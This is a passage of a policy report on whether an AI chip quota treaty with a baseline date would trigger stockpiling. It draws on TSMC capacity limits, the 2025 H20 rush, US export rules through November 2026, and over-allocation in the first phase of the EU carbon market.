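Under a freeze with a baseline date set two years ahead, the cap would be nearly seven times the present stock, even if nobody bought extra chips because of the treaty. Under a share rule, ordinary growth matters only if some countries' stocks grow faster than others'.

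A rush would add much less. If TSMC ordered extra packaging tools on the day that parties first expected a quota, the tools would arrive after seven months at the earliest. Packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip ships, so the first extra chips would ship after about nine months. If TSMC shipped 25% more than planned from then on, which is generous for a company already doubling its capacity, the world's stock would be no higher than otherwise six months after the order, about 5% higher after 12 months and 17% higher after 24.

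TSMC might not want to expand even that much, because the treaty that causes the rush would also limit chip purchases afterwards, leaving TSMC with tools it no longer needed. It would probably ask customers to pay for the extra capacity in advance, which few would do based on a rumour about a treaty.

### What happens when chips are sold out

If factories can't make more chips, a rush to buy them mostly raises prices and changes who gets the chips. Buyers are already bidding against each other, even though no quota is expected. Epoch AI estimates that the price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC may raise packaging prices by up to 20%, and that customers who want more than their original allocation may have to pay extra, although TSMC has not confirmed this. If a quota were coming, buyers would also be willing to pay for the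 extra quota each chip would bring, so prices could rise much further.

Buyers with plenty of cash or long-term contracts would benefit. Countries with neither would lose chips they had expected to get, and their baselines would be lower than if nobody had proposed a treaty.

Companies can gain computing power by renting chips that are already installed. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equals about 2% of all AI compute running at the end of 2025. If a government divided its quota among companies by the chips they use, one such lease could shift a noticeable part of the baseline from one company to another within weeks.

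Keeping old chips that companies would otherwise scrap needs no factory or new building, but it would hardly change the totals. Companies replace their servers every three to six years, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy note, so the chips now due for scrapping date mostly from 2022 or earlier. Epoch AI's sales table implies that Nvidia's 2022 AI chip sales came to about 270,000 H100-equivalents, little more than 1% of the roughly 20 million the industry had sold by the end of 2025. The share of old chips stays small as long as the stock keeps growing quickly. At 2.6-fold growth a year, chips more than four years old make up about 2% of all the computing power ever sold. High rental prices also give owners a reason to keep old chips whether or not they expect a quota.

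### China's own chips

TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips and has limited capacity, so when one country gets more of them, others usually get fewer. Chips made in China's own factories, such as Huawei's Ascend, add to the world's supply without reducing what foreign buyers can get. Beijing can also encourage this extra production directly, without bidding against American cloud companies.

However, only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, compared with 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's older sales estimates, which are rough for Huawei, put Huawei's output in the first quarter of 2024 at about 45,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia sold about 550,000 in H100s and H200s alone. Doubling Huawei's output would therefore have added less to the world's supply than a 10% rise in Nvidia's. Huawei's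 data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. US export controls also restrict the chipmaking tools and HBM that Chinese companies can import, so money alone may not raise production quickly.

This weakens the case for China to hold out for a later baseline date. Suppose China starts with 10% of the world's chips and doubles its stock in a year, while everyone else's grows 2.6-fold. China's share falls to about 8%, and under a share rule its quota would shrink too. Delay would then help China only if its stock grew faster than the world's, which would probably require large imports, a big jump in domestic production or American restraint. Under a freeze, waiting would let China keep twice as many chips, but the American lead would be wider.

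### Would chips in a warehouse count?

By the end of 2025 companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. The others were waiting to be installed or had not yet reached the final buyer, since Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers to a server maker. A baseline that counted every chip sold would have been 25% to 67% higher than one that counted only running chips. On the figures above, a rush could not add that much in two years.

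If chips in storage count, a buyer only has to wait for delivery and can ignore buildings and power, the slowest steps. The MIRI draft seems to define a cluster broadly enough that its register would include a warehouse full of chips. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy expect that some chips may end up in warehouses anyway, if delivery dates become fixed years ahead and the power is late.

Storing chips is expensive. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a buyer who stores a $40,000 chip for a year could have bought the same computing power for about $31,000 by waiting. Stored chips also earn no rent, whereas a 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can bring in nearly $200 million a month. Companies with power available would therefore rather install their chips. Storing them makes most sense for a government or company that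 has nowhere to install them but expects the quota to be valuable for years.

If quotas counted only running chips, buyers would have little reason to stockpile chips in warehouses, but they would then compete for buildings and power. That would favour places where data centres can be built quickly. A data centre approved 24 months before the baseline date would be starting up by that date in Texas, while a similar one in Germany would still be a year and a half from opening.

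### How to tell a rush from ordinary growth

Total sales are a poor guide to whether buyers are rushing to stockpile chips. On the current trend, the computing power of newly sold chips rises by about 26% each quarter, and sales of individual products are much less steady. The computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, mostly because of higher volumes and a more powerful model. Sales can also dip while buyers wait for a new generation. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a rush that added 5% would probably go unnoticed.

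Where the chips go is more informative. Companies normally buy chips to fill buildings that have power, but stockpilers might buy them with no building ready, which would widen the gap between chips sold and chips running. Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips and, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), who uses them. It also tracks the construction of large data centres through satellite images and building permits. If a country's chip imports rose sharply while its construction sites showed no change, stockpiling would be one of the likelier explanations.

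The timing of purchases would also help identify stockpilers. They would pay extra for delivery just before the baseline date and lose interest just after it, whereas a company that needed the computing power would still want a chip that arrived a month late. Similarly, owners who kept old chips switched on even after rental prices fell below the cost of running them would probably be holding them for the count.

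All of these signs have innocent explanations. Chips can sit in a warehouse because a power transformer is late, and a shortage makes everyone pay for early delivery. Customs records also miss some trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. An observer could be more confident that buyers are stockpiling for a quota after comparing those who expect one based on holdings with those who don't. A chip shortage or a new Nvidia model would affect both groups, while a rush for quota should show up only among buyers who expect to gain from it.

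## Have chip buyers stockpiled ahead of restrictions before?

Chinese technology companies rushed to buy AI chips before the United States restricted sales in April 2025. In three months they ordered more than a year's supply of one Nvidia chip, but Nvidia delivered less than a third of it before sales stopped. The evidence of a rush before later US rules is much weaker. No government has based a quota on chip holdings, so buying ahead of export controls is the closest guide to how companies might behave before such a quota.

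### The H20 rush of early 2025

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for Chinese customers, and by early 2025 the H20 was the best it could legally sell them. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, first published in Nikkei Asia, puts the H20's computing power at about a tenth of the H100's for training models and a fifth for running them.

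On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export H20s to China. On the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Nvidia said it had no grace period to sell its remaining stock.

Buyers had no official notice, but they had expected the restriction for months. KrASIA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for it in 2024. They asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s as soon as possible, ideally by the end of May 2025. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company said that every major company in the industry had been stockpiling.

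The Standard's *Chinese firms place US16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* repeats the most widely quoted figure for the orders, which The Information, a technology news site, got from two anonymous people. Fortune (2025) gives analysts' estimates of the previous year's sales, and Nvidia (2025) reports its deliveries in its quarterly results.

| H20 orders and sales | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
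| Delivered in 2024 | About $12 billion (1 million chips) | Fortune |
| Ordered, January to March 2025 | At least $16 billion | The Standard |
| Delivered, 27 January to 9 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | Nvidia |
| Not shipped that quarter because of the rule | $2.5 billion | Nvidia |
| Sales lost in the next quarter | About $8 billion | Nvidia |

Nvidia's three figures add up to $15.1 billion, which makes the $16 billion reported by anonymous sources easier to believe. Both amounts are close to Nvidia's total sales in China in the year to January 2025, which were $17.11 billion according to GuruFocus' *Chinese Tech Giants Place $16B in Nvidia AI Chip Orders* (2025).

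Orders rose far more than deliveries. H20 sales averaged $3–4 billion a quarter in 2024 after the chip went on sale in the first half of the year, so the $16 billion of orders was four or five times the usual rate. Deliveries in the ten weeks before the rule ran at only 1.5 to 2 times the 2024 rate. Much of that increase may have been ordinary growth, since Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales rose 73% in the year to April 2025. Someone counting chips as they arrived in China might have noticed nothing unusual.

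The main alternative explanation for the orders is demand created by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose cheap models became very popular in early 2025. In February, Tencent began building DeepSeek's model into WeChat, its messaging app, which required far more computing power. Fortune attributes the surge in orders to this kind of demand, while MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips in First 3 Months* (2025) attributes it to fear of a ban.

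Both motives probably mattered. DeepSeek can't be the whole explanation, because companies were already preparing in 2024. Even if it had immediately doubled Chinese demand, orders for the quarter would have been $6–8 billion, which leaves at least half of the $16 billion unexplained. But the doubling is a guess, and no public data show how much each motive contributed.

Stockpiling H20s was also a cheap precaution. The executive who described it to Nikkei Asia added, "given its strong performance, why not?" If the ban had never come, the companies would have used the chips anyway and lost little beyond some interest, so even a modest chance of a ban justified ordering early. They seem to have bought chips they had a use for, but sooner than planned.

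This rush would have added less than 1% to a baseline of the world's chip holdings, even counting the chips Nvidia would have sold anyway. At $12,000 each, the $4.6 billion of H20s delivered in those ten weeks comes to about 380,000 chips, or 38,000 H100-equivalents if an H20 counts as a tenth of an H100. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world was running four to five million H100-equivalents at the start of 2025. If China had a tenth of that stock, the deliveries raised its own holdings by 7–10%, and the full $16 billion of orders would have raised them by a quarter or more.

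Nvidia bore part of the cost of the rush, taking a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for supplies it had promised to buy, because the chip had no market outside China. That loss gives chipmakers another reason to demand advance payment from customers rushing to buy before a treaty.

### Country allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to a system of national quotas than any other US chip rule so far. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, with most of its requirements due to start in May. Its caps on Tier 2 countries covered only new shipments, so chips delivered to a buyer there before May would not have counted against the country's allocation. That was a good reason to buy early, although early purchases would not have increased the allocation.

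It is unclear whether buyers in Tier 2 countries acted on this. They had reason to doubt that the rule would last, because Donald Trump took office a few days after its publication. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and American allies. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

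Anyone who had paid extra to buy chips before the Diffusion Rule's limits took effect would have gained nothing. A compute treaty could collapse in the same way between signing and the baseline date, so buyers who remember the rule may wait for more certainty before spending much.

### A cap of 75,000 chips per buyer

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is about as fast as an H100 and six times as fast as an H20. US officials then considered capping sales at 75,000 for each Chinese company, within an overall limit of about a million, according to The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*, a Bloomberg report from March 2026. AMD's equivalent chips would count towards the same cap. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia that they wanted more than twice as many H200s as the cap would allow.

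Chinese companies could not rush to buy before this cap as they had with the H20, because every H200 sale already required a licence. They could at most apply for more. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* summarises US House committee records showing applications to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. The Commerce Department approved about 879,000.

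The 3.4 million figure is a poor measure of a rush to buy. It covers the months before and after the cap became public, and applicants are not committed to buying anything. The Business Times reports that most H200 applications were for chips to be used outside China, a use the US government then ruled out. Applicants also have a reason to ask for more than they want when officials ration licences.

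Very few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. In May 2026, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that ten companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each but had held back after guidance from the Chinese government. By August, Nvidia had delivered about 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

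The Chinese government's guidance made a large difference to China's holdings. If China's share of world sales was about 10%, it had received roughly two million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The 879,000 approved chips would have increased that total by more than 40%, while the 20,000 known deliveries increased it by 1%.

The licences also leave unclear what counts as one buyer. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports approvals of 75,000 chips for Alibaba but 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries. James gives the cap as up to 100,000 per company, so officials may have treated the subsidiaries as separate customers, or the cap may have changed. If every customer gets the same cap, a company can get more chips by splitting in two. A holdings-based quota avoids this problem, because two companies with 50,000 chips each would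 get the same total quota as one with 100,000.

### The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres

Chinese companies that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can still rent them in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. In mid-November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments.

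Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100-equivalents) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that share workloads count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer across several linked sites. An operator must also get permission if it starts using chips already installed abroad to serve a Chinese customer above the threshold (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

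The rule has exceptions. According to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026), Chinese companies may still rent chips in data centres in the US and may use foreign chips to run systems that recommend content.

The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after it went on public display. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Shipments already on their way may go ahead under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Neither grace period leaves much room for a last-minute rush, because they cover only data centres that already had Chinese customers when the rule was published and chips that had already shipped by then.

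Companies had some warning before publication. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported on 31 August that such a rule was under discussion, more than 11 weeks before it took effect. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 12 November that some Chinese companies had contacted foreign data centres about reserving chips. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing the same, and smaller AI companies were considering it.

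This is weak evidence of a rush. It comes from three anonymous people who gave no quantities and mostly described discussions. They also linked the companies' worries to a scandal at Nvidia that had broken only days earlier, so the companies may have had closer to one week's notice than eleven.

Rental prices are little evidence of a large rush. Renting an Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. A wave of Chinese reservations should have pushed prices up. But a brief rise would not show in these figures, because one is from before the reported rush and the other is from after the rule.

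Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reacted to the rule by cancelling a $150 million lease of B300s in Indonesia and suspending talks on other deals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Data centres in Asia began offering their spare capacity to American customers. These reports date from the first days of the rule, and some Chinese customers may return if BIS grants licences.

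Reserving chips in advance might not have helped Chinese companies much. Companies kept the H20s they bought before the April 2025 ban, but a data centre operator that signed a large lease with a Chinese company in October 2026 needs a licence to continue the service past the following February. Even a short lease could help a company under a quota that counted chips by user, because the company could give up the chips a month after the baseline date and keep the larger quota.

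### How far the comparison goes

A chip bought before an export ban gives its owner only computing power, though that power becomes more valuable once replacements are hard to get. H20s stockpiled in 2025 will be of little use by the early 2030s. A chip bought before a quota's baseline date would also bring a permit, which its owner could use for a newer chip when the old one wore out. A quota should therefore cause a bigger rush than a ban if buyers are equally sure that either is coming.

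Chinese companies were probably much surer of the H20 ban than they would be of a quota. They had already seen the US government restrict Nvidia's sales to China in 2022 and tighten the limits in 2023, but no country has ever signed a treaty limiting AI chips. The H20 orders show what companies did when they thought a restriction was very likely, and are weak evidence of how they would respond to a 10% chance of a quota.

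A quota would also change which chips people bought. The H20 cost about $12,000 and had a tenth of the H100's training power, or $120,000 per H100-equivalent, almost four times what an H100 costs. Chinese companies paid that because the H20 ran existing models well and they could not legally buy anything better. Someone who wanted the largest possible baseline would look for the cheapest computing power that inspectors would count, even if it was less useful.

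The biggest difference between the H20 ban and a worldwide quota may be which buyers have reason to stockpile. H20s brought in only about 12% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter of the ban, and the ban did not apply to American cloud companies, so they had no reason to rush their orders. When the US government later allowed H200 sales to China, it made exporters declare that these would not leave American customers short. A worldwide quota would also apply to American customers, who would compete with everyone else for the same limited supply, so the gap between orders and deliveries would probably be even wider than it was for the H20.

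The US government wanted fewer advanced chips in China, so it had good reason to act before Chinese companies could stock up, whereas before a treaty, each government might gain from letting its own companies buy more. Buyers would also be harder to surprise. The US could impose the H20 rule overnight because it needed nobody's consent, but countries would have to negotiate a treaty's baseline date, probably over months, while chip buyers followed the talks in the news.

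## Why did the first phase of the EU carbon market hand out too many permits?

Under the European Union's carbon market, governments gave factories and power stations about 4% more permits in 2005 than they needed that year. Part of the surplus came from companies cutting their emissions. Most of the rest probably arose because governments wanted to give industry about as much as it would need, and estimated that need from companies' own figures and from forecasts that tended to be too high. There is little evidence that companies polluted more beforehand to earn extra permits. The carbon market is closer to a holdings-based chip quota than export controls are, because it set limits according to past quantities, though export controls do show how chip buyers react to a coming ban.

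### How a plant got its permits

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) started on 1 January 2005. It covers power stations, refineries and makers of steel, cement, glass, ceramics and paper. These produced about 40% of the EU's carbon dioxide, according to *Stringency and Distribution in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (Kettner, Köppl and colleagues, 2007). A plant must hand in one permit for every tonne it emits. It can buy permits if it has too few and sell any it does not need. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, companies paid a fine of €40 for each tonne they emitted without a permit.

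Each of the 25 member states wrote a national allocation plan, which set the country's total and each plant's share, so no single cap was set for the whole EU. EU law required governments to give away at least 95% of the permits, and only four planned to auction any. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could reject a plan. *The Allocation of European Union Allowances* (Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman, 2006) describes the Commission as focusing on keeping totals from being too generous and stopping governments from adjusting allocations afterwards.

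Most governments divided the national total among industries, then divided each industry's total among its plants in proportion to their past emissions:

plant's permits = industry total × plant's baseline ÷ industry's baseline

A hypothetical cement plant emitted 480,000, 500,000 and 520,000 tonnes in 2001, 2002 and 2003. Its baseline is the average, 500,000 tonnes, which is 5% of the whole cement industry's baseline of 10 million. The government expects the industry's emissions to grow by 6%, to 10.6 million tonnes, and reserves 2% of that amount for new plants. Existing plants share the remaining 10.388 million permits a year, and this plant gets 5% of them, or 519,400.

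If the plant alone overstates its baseline by 5% and the industry total stays fixed, it gains about 24,600 permits, all from other cement plants. If every plant overstates by 5% and the government bases the total on their figures, the total rises by 5% and no plant loses permits.

Within each country, the system resembled the share rule described earlier for chips. Plants competed for a fixed total, and Buchner and colleagues found that companies worried as much about their competitors' allocations as about increasing their own. Between countries, the system was closer to the freeze. Each government set its total according to its own plants' past and expected emissions, and a generous plan in Poland took no permits away from Spain.

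Governments had good national emissions figures, calculated from total energy use, but often did not know what individual plants had emitted. The EU adopted the law in October 2003 and wanted the plans by March 2004, and many governments had no legal power to demand data, so they asked companies to volunteer it. Where older plant records existed, they could differ from the new submissions by up to 20%. Germany wanted to use 1990 as its base year, which would have rewarded companies that had already cut their emissions, but nobody could recover reliable plant figures for that year.

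Most countries therefore used recent years as the baseline, and some let plants pick favourable ones. British plants could leave out an unrepresentative year of low emissions. Plants in Spain, Denmark and the Czech Republic could use their most recent emissions if these were above the average. Hungary negotiated a baseline with each large emitter.

Governments then added expected growth. Steel and paper would grow at different rates, so each industry needed its own forecast, and groups of companies within an industry argued for separate forecasts too. Britain started with 14 industrial sectors and ended with 52. Where a government expected a shortage of permits, it usually gave other industries what they were likely to need and gave power stations fewer than they needed, because power companies faced little competition from outside the EU and could cut emissions by burning gas instead of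 coal.

All 25 governments also kept a reserve of free permits for new plants. Kettner and colleagues put the reserves at 4.7% of all permits. Among the ten countries that Buchner and colleagues studied, the reserves ranged from 0.5% in Germany and Poland to 6.5% in Britain and Italy. Most governments took permits away from plants that closed, so that companies could not move production abroad and keep the permits. Most governments planned to sell any permits left in the reserve, which could add to a surplus, but Germany and Spain planned to cancel them.

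### How large the surplus was

In May 2006 the Commission published verified emissions for 2005, the first reliable figures for individual plants. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) compared them with each plant's permits and found a surplus of about 81 million permits, or 3.9%. With a second year of data, *Over-allocation or abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) put emissions about 3% below allocations over 2005 and 2006.

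A surplus does not prove that governments issued too many permits. A plant may have permits left because it cut its emissions, or because it sold less cement than expected. Ellerman and Buchner therefore define over-allocation as issuing more permits than plants would have used without the system. The surplus then has two parts:

surplus = (permits − emissions without the system) + (emissions without the system − actual emissions)

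The permit surplus is the sum of over-allocation and abatement, which is the amount by which the system reduced emissions. Only the total can be measured directly, because nobody can observe what plants would have emitted without the system.

Ellerman and Buchner calculated a net ratio for each country to see where over-allocation was likely. They subtracted the total shortfall of plants with too few permits from the total surplus of plants with spare permits, then divided the result by the total surplus. The ratio is 1 if no plant fell short. For a country with an overall shortage, the ratio is negative, and they divided by the total shortfall instead. The table applies this method to their data.

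| Country | Permits, 2005 (millions) | Emissions, 2005 (million tonnes) | Surplus | Net ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | 51.1% | 1.00 |
| Czech Republic | 96.9 | 82.5 | 14.9% | 0.99 |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | 12.7% | 0.82 |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | 4.2% | 0.45 |
| Italy | 215.8 | 225.3 | −4.4% | −0.34 |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −17.7% | −0.72 |
| 23 countries | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | 3.9% | 0.31 |

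Ordinary differences between plants should leave some of them short of permits, so a ratio near 1 suggests that a government was generous to everyone. Ellerman and Buchner tried a threshold of 0.6. Eleven countries, which issued 71% of the permits, fell below it. The others had a combined surplus of about 100 million permits, and Ellerman and Buchner thought over-allocation might be at most that large. They warned that the threshold is a matter of judgement and that some plants in those countries may have cut their emissions. Kettner and colleagues avoid the word "over-allocation" for a similar reason.

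Ellerman and Buchner estimated abatement by adjusting the baselines in the national plans, about 2,078 million tonnes, for economic growth and the usual fall in emissions per unit of output. They estimated that without the system, emissions in 2005 would have been 2,150 million tonnes, 144 million more than plants emitted. But the same method implied that eastern European plants had cut emissions by 12%, against 5% in the west, even though several eastern governments were late in setting up the registries that plants needed for trading. Ellerman and Buchner thought it more likely that the eastern baselines were too high, and concluded that abatement was probably between 50 and 200 million tonnes.

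With that range and a surplus of 81 million, the first bracket of the equation could be between minus 119 million and plus 31 million. The EU as a whole may therefore have issued fewer permits than plants would have used without the system, even though Lithuania almost certainly issued too many.

*Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson and Di Maria, 2011) estimated the missing quantity with a dynamic panel model, which uses data from many countries over many years and lets each year's emissions depend partly on the previous year's. The paper compared the model's prediction for 2005–07 with permits and actual emissions. An earlier version with the same title (Anderson, Di Maria and Convery, 2009) used the same approach and got quite different numbers.

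| Estimate for 2005–07 | 2009 draft | 2011 article |
|---|---|---|
| Over-allocation (million permits) | 376 | 280 |
| Abatement (million tonnes) | 107 | 247 |
| Extra emissions (million tonnes) | 119 | 73 |
| Net change in emissions (million tonnes) | +12 | −174 |

The published over-allocation figure is about 93 million permits a year, close to Ellerman and Buchner's 100 million. The abatement estimate changed much more between the draft, in which the system slightly raised emissions, and the article, in which it clearly reduced them. Any error in the model's prediction also counts as either abatement or extra emissions, so a mild winter could look like an effect of the carbon market.

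### Why permits became worthless

Permits cost about €10 when the market opened and later reached almost €30. Grubb and Neuhoff (2006), in *Allocation and Competitiveness in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme*, give two main reasons for the rise. The Commission was resisting larger allocations, and expensive gas was pushing power companies back to coal, which produces more carbon dioxide.

Traders knew how many permits existed but could only guess how many the plants would need. On 25 April 2006 the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allocations. More countries reported over the next three days, and by Friday 28 April the permit price had fallen to €13.35, 54% below Monday's €29.20. It stayed near €15 until late September, then fell again, and was close to zero by the end of 2007.

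The last part of the fall had much to do with a rule that stopped companies from carrying first-phase permits into the second phase, which ran from 2008 to 2012. A permit left over at the end of 2007 was useless. Its price therefore depended mostly on the chance that the market would run short before then:

price ≈ chance of a shortage × price in a shortage

If permits would cost €40 in a shortage, the same as the fine, a permit price of €29.20 corresponds to a 73% chance of a shortage and €13.35 to a 33% chance. The price in a shortage would have been higher than €40, since a company that paid the fine still owed the permit. As the deadline approached and plants still had permits to spare, the chance of a shortage fell towards zero, and the price fell with it.

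Because companies could not keep first-phase permits for use in the second phase, the final price is almost no guide to the size of the surplus. A 1% surplus would have made permits as worthless as a 10% surplus. If companies had been able to keep their permits, the price would have reflected what they expected to pay for permits from 2008 onward. However, Grubb and Neuhoff warned that carrying the surplus forward without correcting its cause could leave the second phase with too many permits as well. Companies could later carry permits out of the second phase, so surplus permits from that phase kept some value.

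### Bad data, high forecasts or deliberate pollution?

Bad data probably contributed, especially in eastern Europe. Companies supplied the emissions figures that would determine their permits, so they had a reason to err on the high side. Officials checked the figures against other records where they could, and competitors had a reason to object to inflated claims. Ellerman and Buchner calculated that if the system had caused no abatement at all, baselines would have had to be 5% too high in the west and 12% too high in the east. They considered both figures unlikely, but knew of no study that had measured the actual bias.

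Good data did not prevent a surplus in Denmark. It was the only country without a serious data problem, because it already had its own carbon market, yet 29% of the permits it issued for 2005 were surplus. This was partly because Denmark issued 40% of its three-year total in the first year. If it had issued equal amounts each year, the surplus would still have been about 15% of the permits issued. The weather may explain some of that, since Danish power stations burn less coal when heavy rain fills the hydroelectric reservoirs in Norway and Sweden.

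High forecasts explain more of the surplus. Grubb and Neuhoff estimate that the national plans set allocations only about 1% below what plants were expected to need. With so small a cut, a forecast that was 5% too high would almost automatically produce a surplus. Forecasts can also be too low, but negotiations tend to push them upwards, even when companies don't lie. Istvan Bart, who contributed to Buchner and colleagues' study, pointed out that every company wants a margin of safety, and that these margins add up to more than any reasonable forecast for the industry.

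Bad luck, such as a recession or mild weather, is a less convincing explanation for the surplus because conditions in 2005 tended to raise emissions. Cement production was up about 6% from 2002, paper 5% and steel 3%. The weather was generally unfavourable, and expensive gas raised emissions from power stations. Grubb and Neuhoff conclude that the surplus could easily have been larger.

The pattern across industries also fits generous planning. Makers of steel, paper and ceramics had surpluses of more than 15%, while power stations were about 3% short. Governments had chosen to protect the manufacturers and restrict permits for power stations, so some of the surplus may have been intentional. The Commission cut 290 million permits from the plans that governments first submitted. Without those cuts, the 2005 surplus would have been roughly 8%.

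Companies deliberately polluting more to get extra permits cannot explain much of the first-phase surplus, because most baselines ended in 2003, the year the EU adopted the law. Companies had some warning, since the Commission first publicly suggested emissions trading in March 2000, and emissions per unit of output fell more slowly after 2000 than in the late 1990s. But that slowdown occurred across whole economies, including in activities the market would never cover, and few companies could have guessed so early which years would count toward their baselines.

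Once the market was running, companies had a clearer reason to pollute. If they expected governments to base second-phase permits on 2005 emissions, emitting more that year would get them more permits later. This might partly explain the 73 million tonnes of extra emissions that Anderson and Di Maria estimated, about 1% of the total. They suggest that uncertainty about future rules may have been a cause. But these emissions came after governments had fixed the first-phase allocations, so they would have reduced the surplus.

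Data on individual plants would provide a better test. Bogachev and Venmans (2026) compare plants covered by the system with similar uncovered plants in the same country and industry to measure the system's effect. This removes many influences that affect both groups, such as fuel prices and recessions. The same comparison for 2005 could show whether covered plants polluted more than they otherwise would have, although any cuts they made because of the carbon price would partly hide the increase.

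### What the EU changed later

For the second phase, the Commission could compare governments' claims with measured emissions, and it cut most of the plans it reviewed. Abrell, Ndoye Faye and Zachmann (2011) studied more than 2,000 companies from 2005 to 2008 and found that both the move to the second phase and the number of permits a company received at the start affected how much it reduced emissions. In a simple model of a permit market, the starting number would have no effect, because a spare permit is worth the same to a company whether it bought the permit or got it free. A generous allocation may therefore have weakened companies' efforts to cut emissions as well as lowering the price of permits.

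Forecasts remained unreliable even with better baselines. The recession of 2008–09 reduced emissions far below what planners had expected, which created another surplus of permits. The Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change and the EU Emissions Trading Scheme (ETS)* also lists allocation methods and reserves for new plants among the problems that the second phase left unresolved.

In 2013 the EU replaced the national totals with a single cap. Most power companies now had to buy their permits, while other industries still received many free under a new formula. Leaving out some reduction factors, it was

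free permits = benchmark × past output

The benchmark is a standard amount of emissions per tonne of product, usually set at the level of the cleanest 10% of plants. Suppose two plants each make a million tonnes of the same product, one emitting 700,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the other 900,000. With a benchmark of 0.7, both get 700,000 permits, whereas the old rule would have given the dirtier plant more. *Free allocations in EU ETS Phase 3* (Sartor, Lecourt and Palliere, 2013) found evidence that benchmarks would reward cleaner plants and reduce differences between countries. A plant could still get more permits by producing more during the base years.

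Governments considered benchmarks for the first phase but could not agree on what to compare. The Netherlands developed 120 before giving up, and the German electricity industry alone asked for 26. Free allocation has also been hard to end. According to Allianz Trade's *Signal without response* (2026), the EU is only now beginning to phase it out.

### What carries over to chips

Negotiators dividing up AI compute could avoid the EU's main mistake by fixing the total before asking countries what they hold or need. A country that exaggerated would then take quota from the others instead of raising the cap, so the others would have a reason to check its figures.

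Europe was helped by having an outside reviewer, the European Commission, which had no factories of its own and could tell governments to ask for fewer permits. A compute treaty may not have an outside reviewer. Under the MIRI draft, a council would review claims, and the United States and China, the two largest claimants, would each have a veto on it.

Poor records should be less of a problem for chips than for carbon. Nobody can go back and measure the carbon dioxide emitted in 1990, but most chips sold last year still exist, and inspectors can count them. They would still need purchase records to learn who owned a chip on a particular day.

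Forecasting would be much harder for AI chips than it was for European emissions. Ellerman and Buchner considered plausible emissions growth rates of 1% and 2% a year, which lead to totals that differ by only about 3% after three years. The two growth rates compared earlier for the world's stock of AI chips, 2.6-fold and threefold a year, lead to totals that differ by a third after two years. A quota based on expected need could easily be wrong by more than the entire European surplus.

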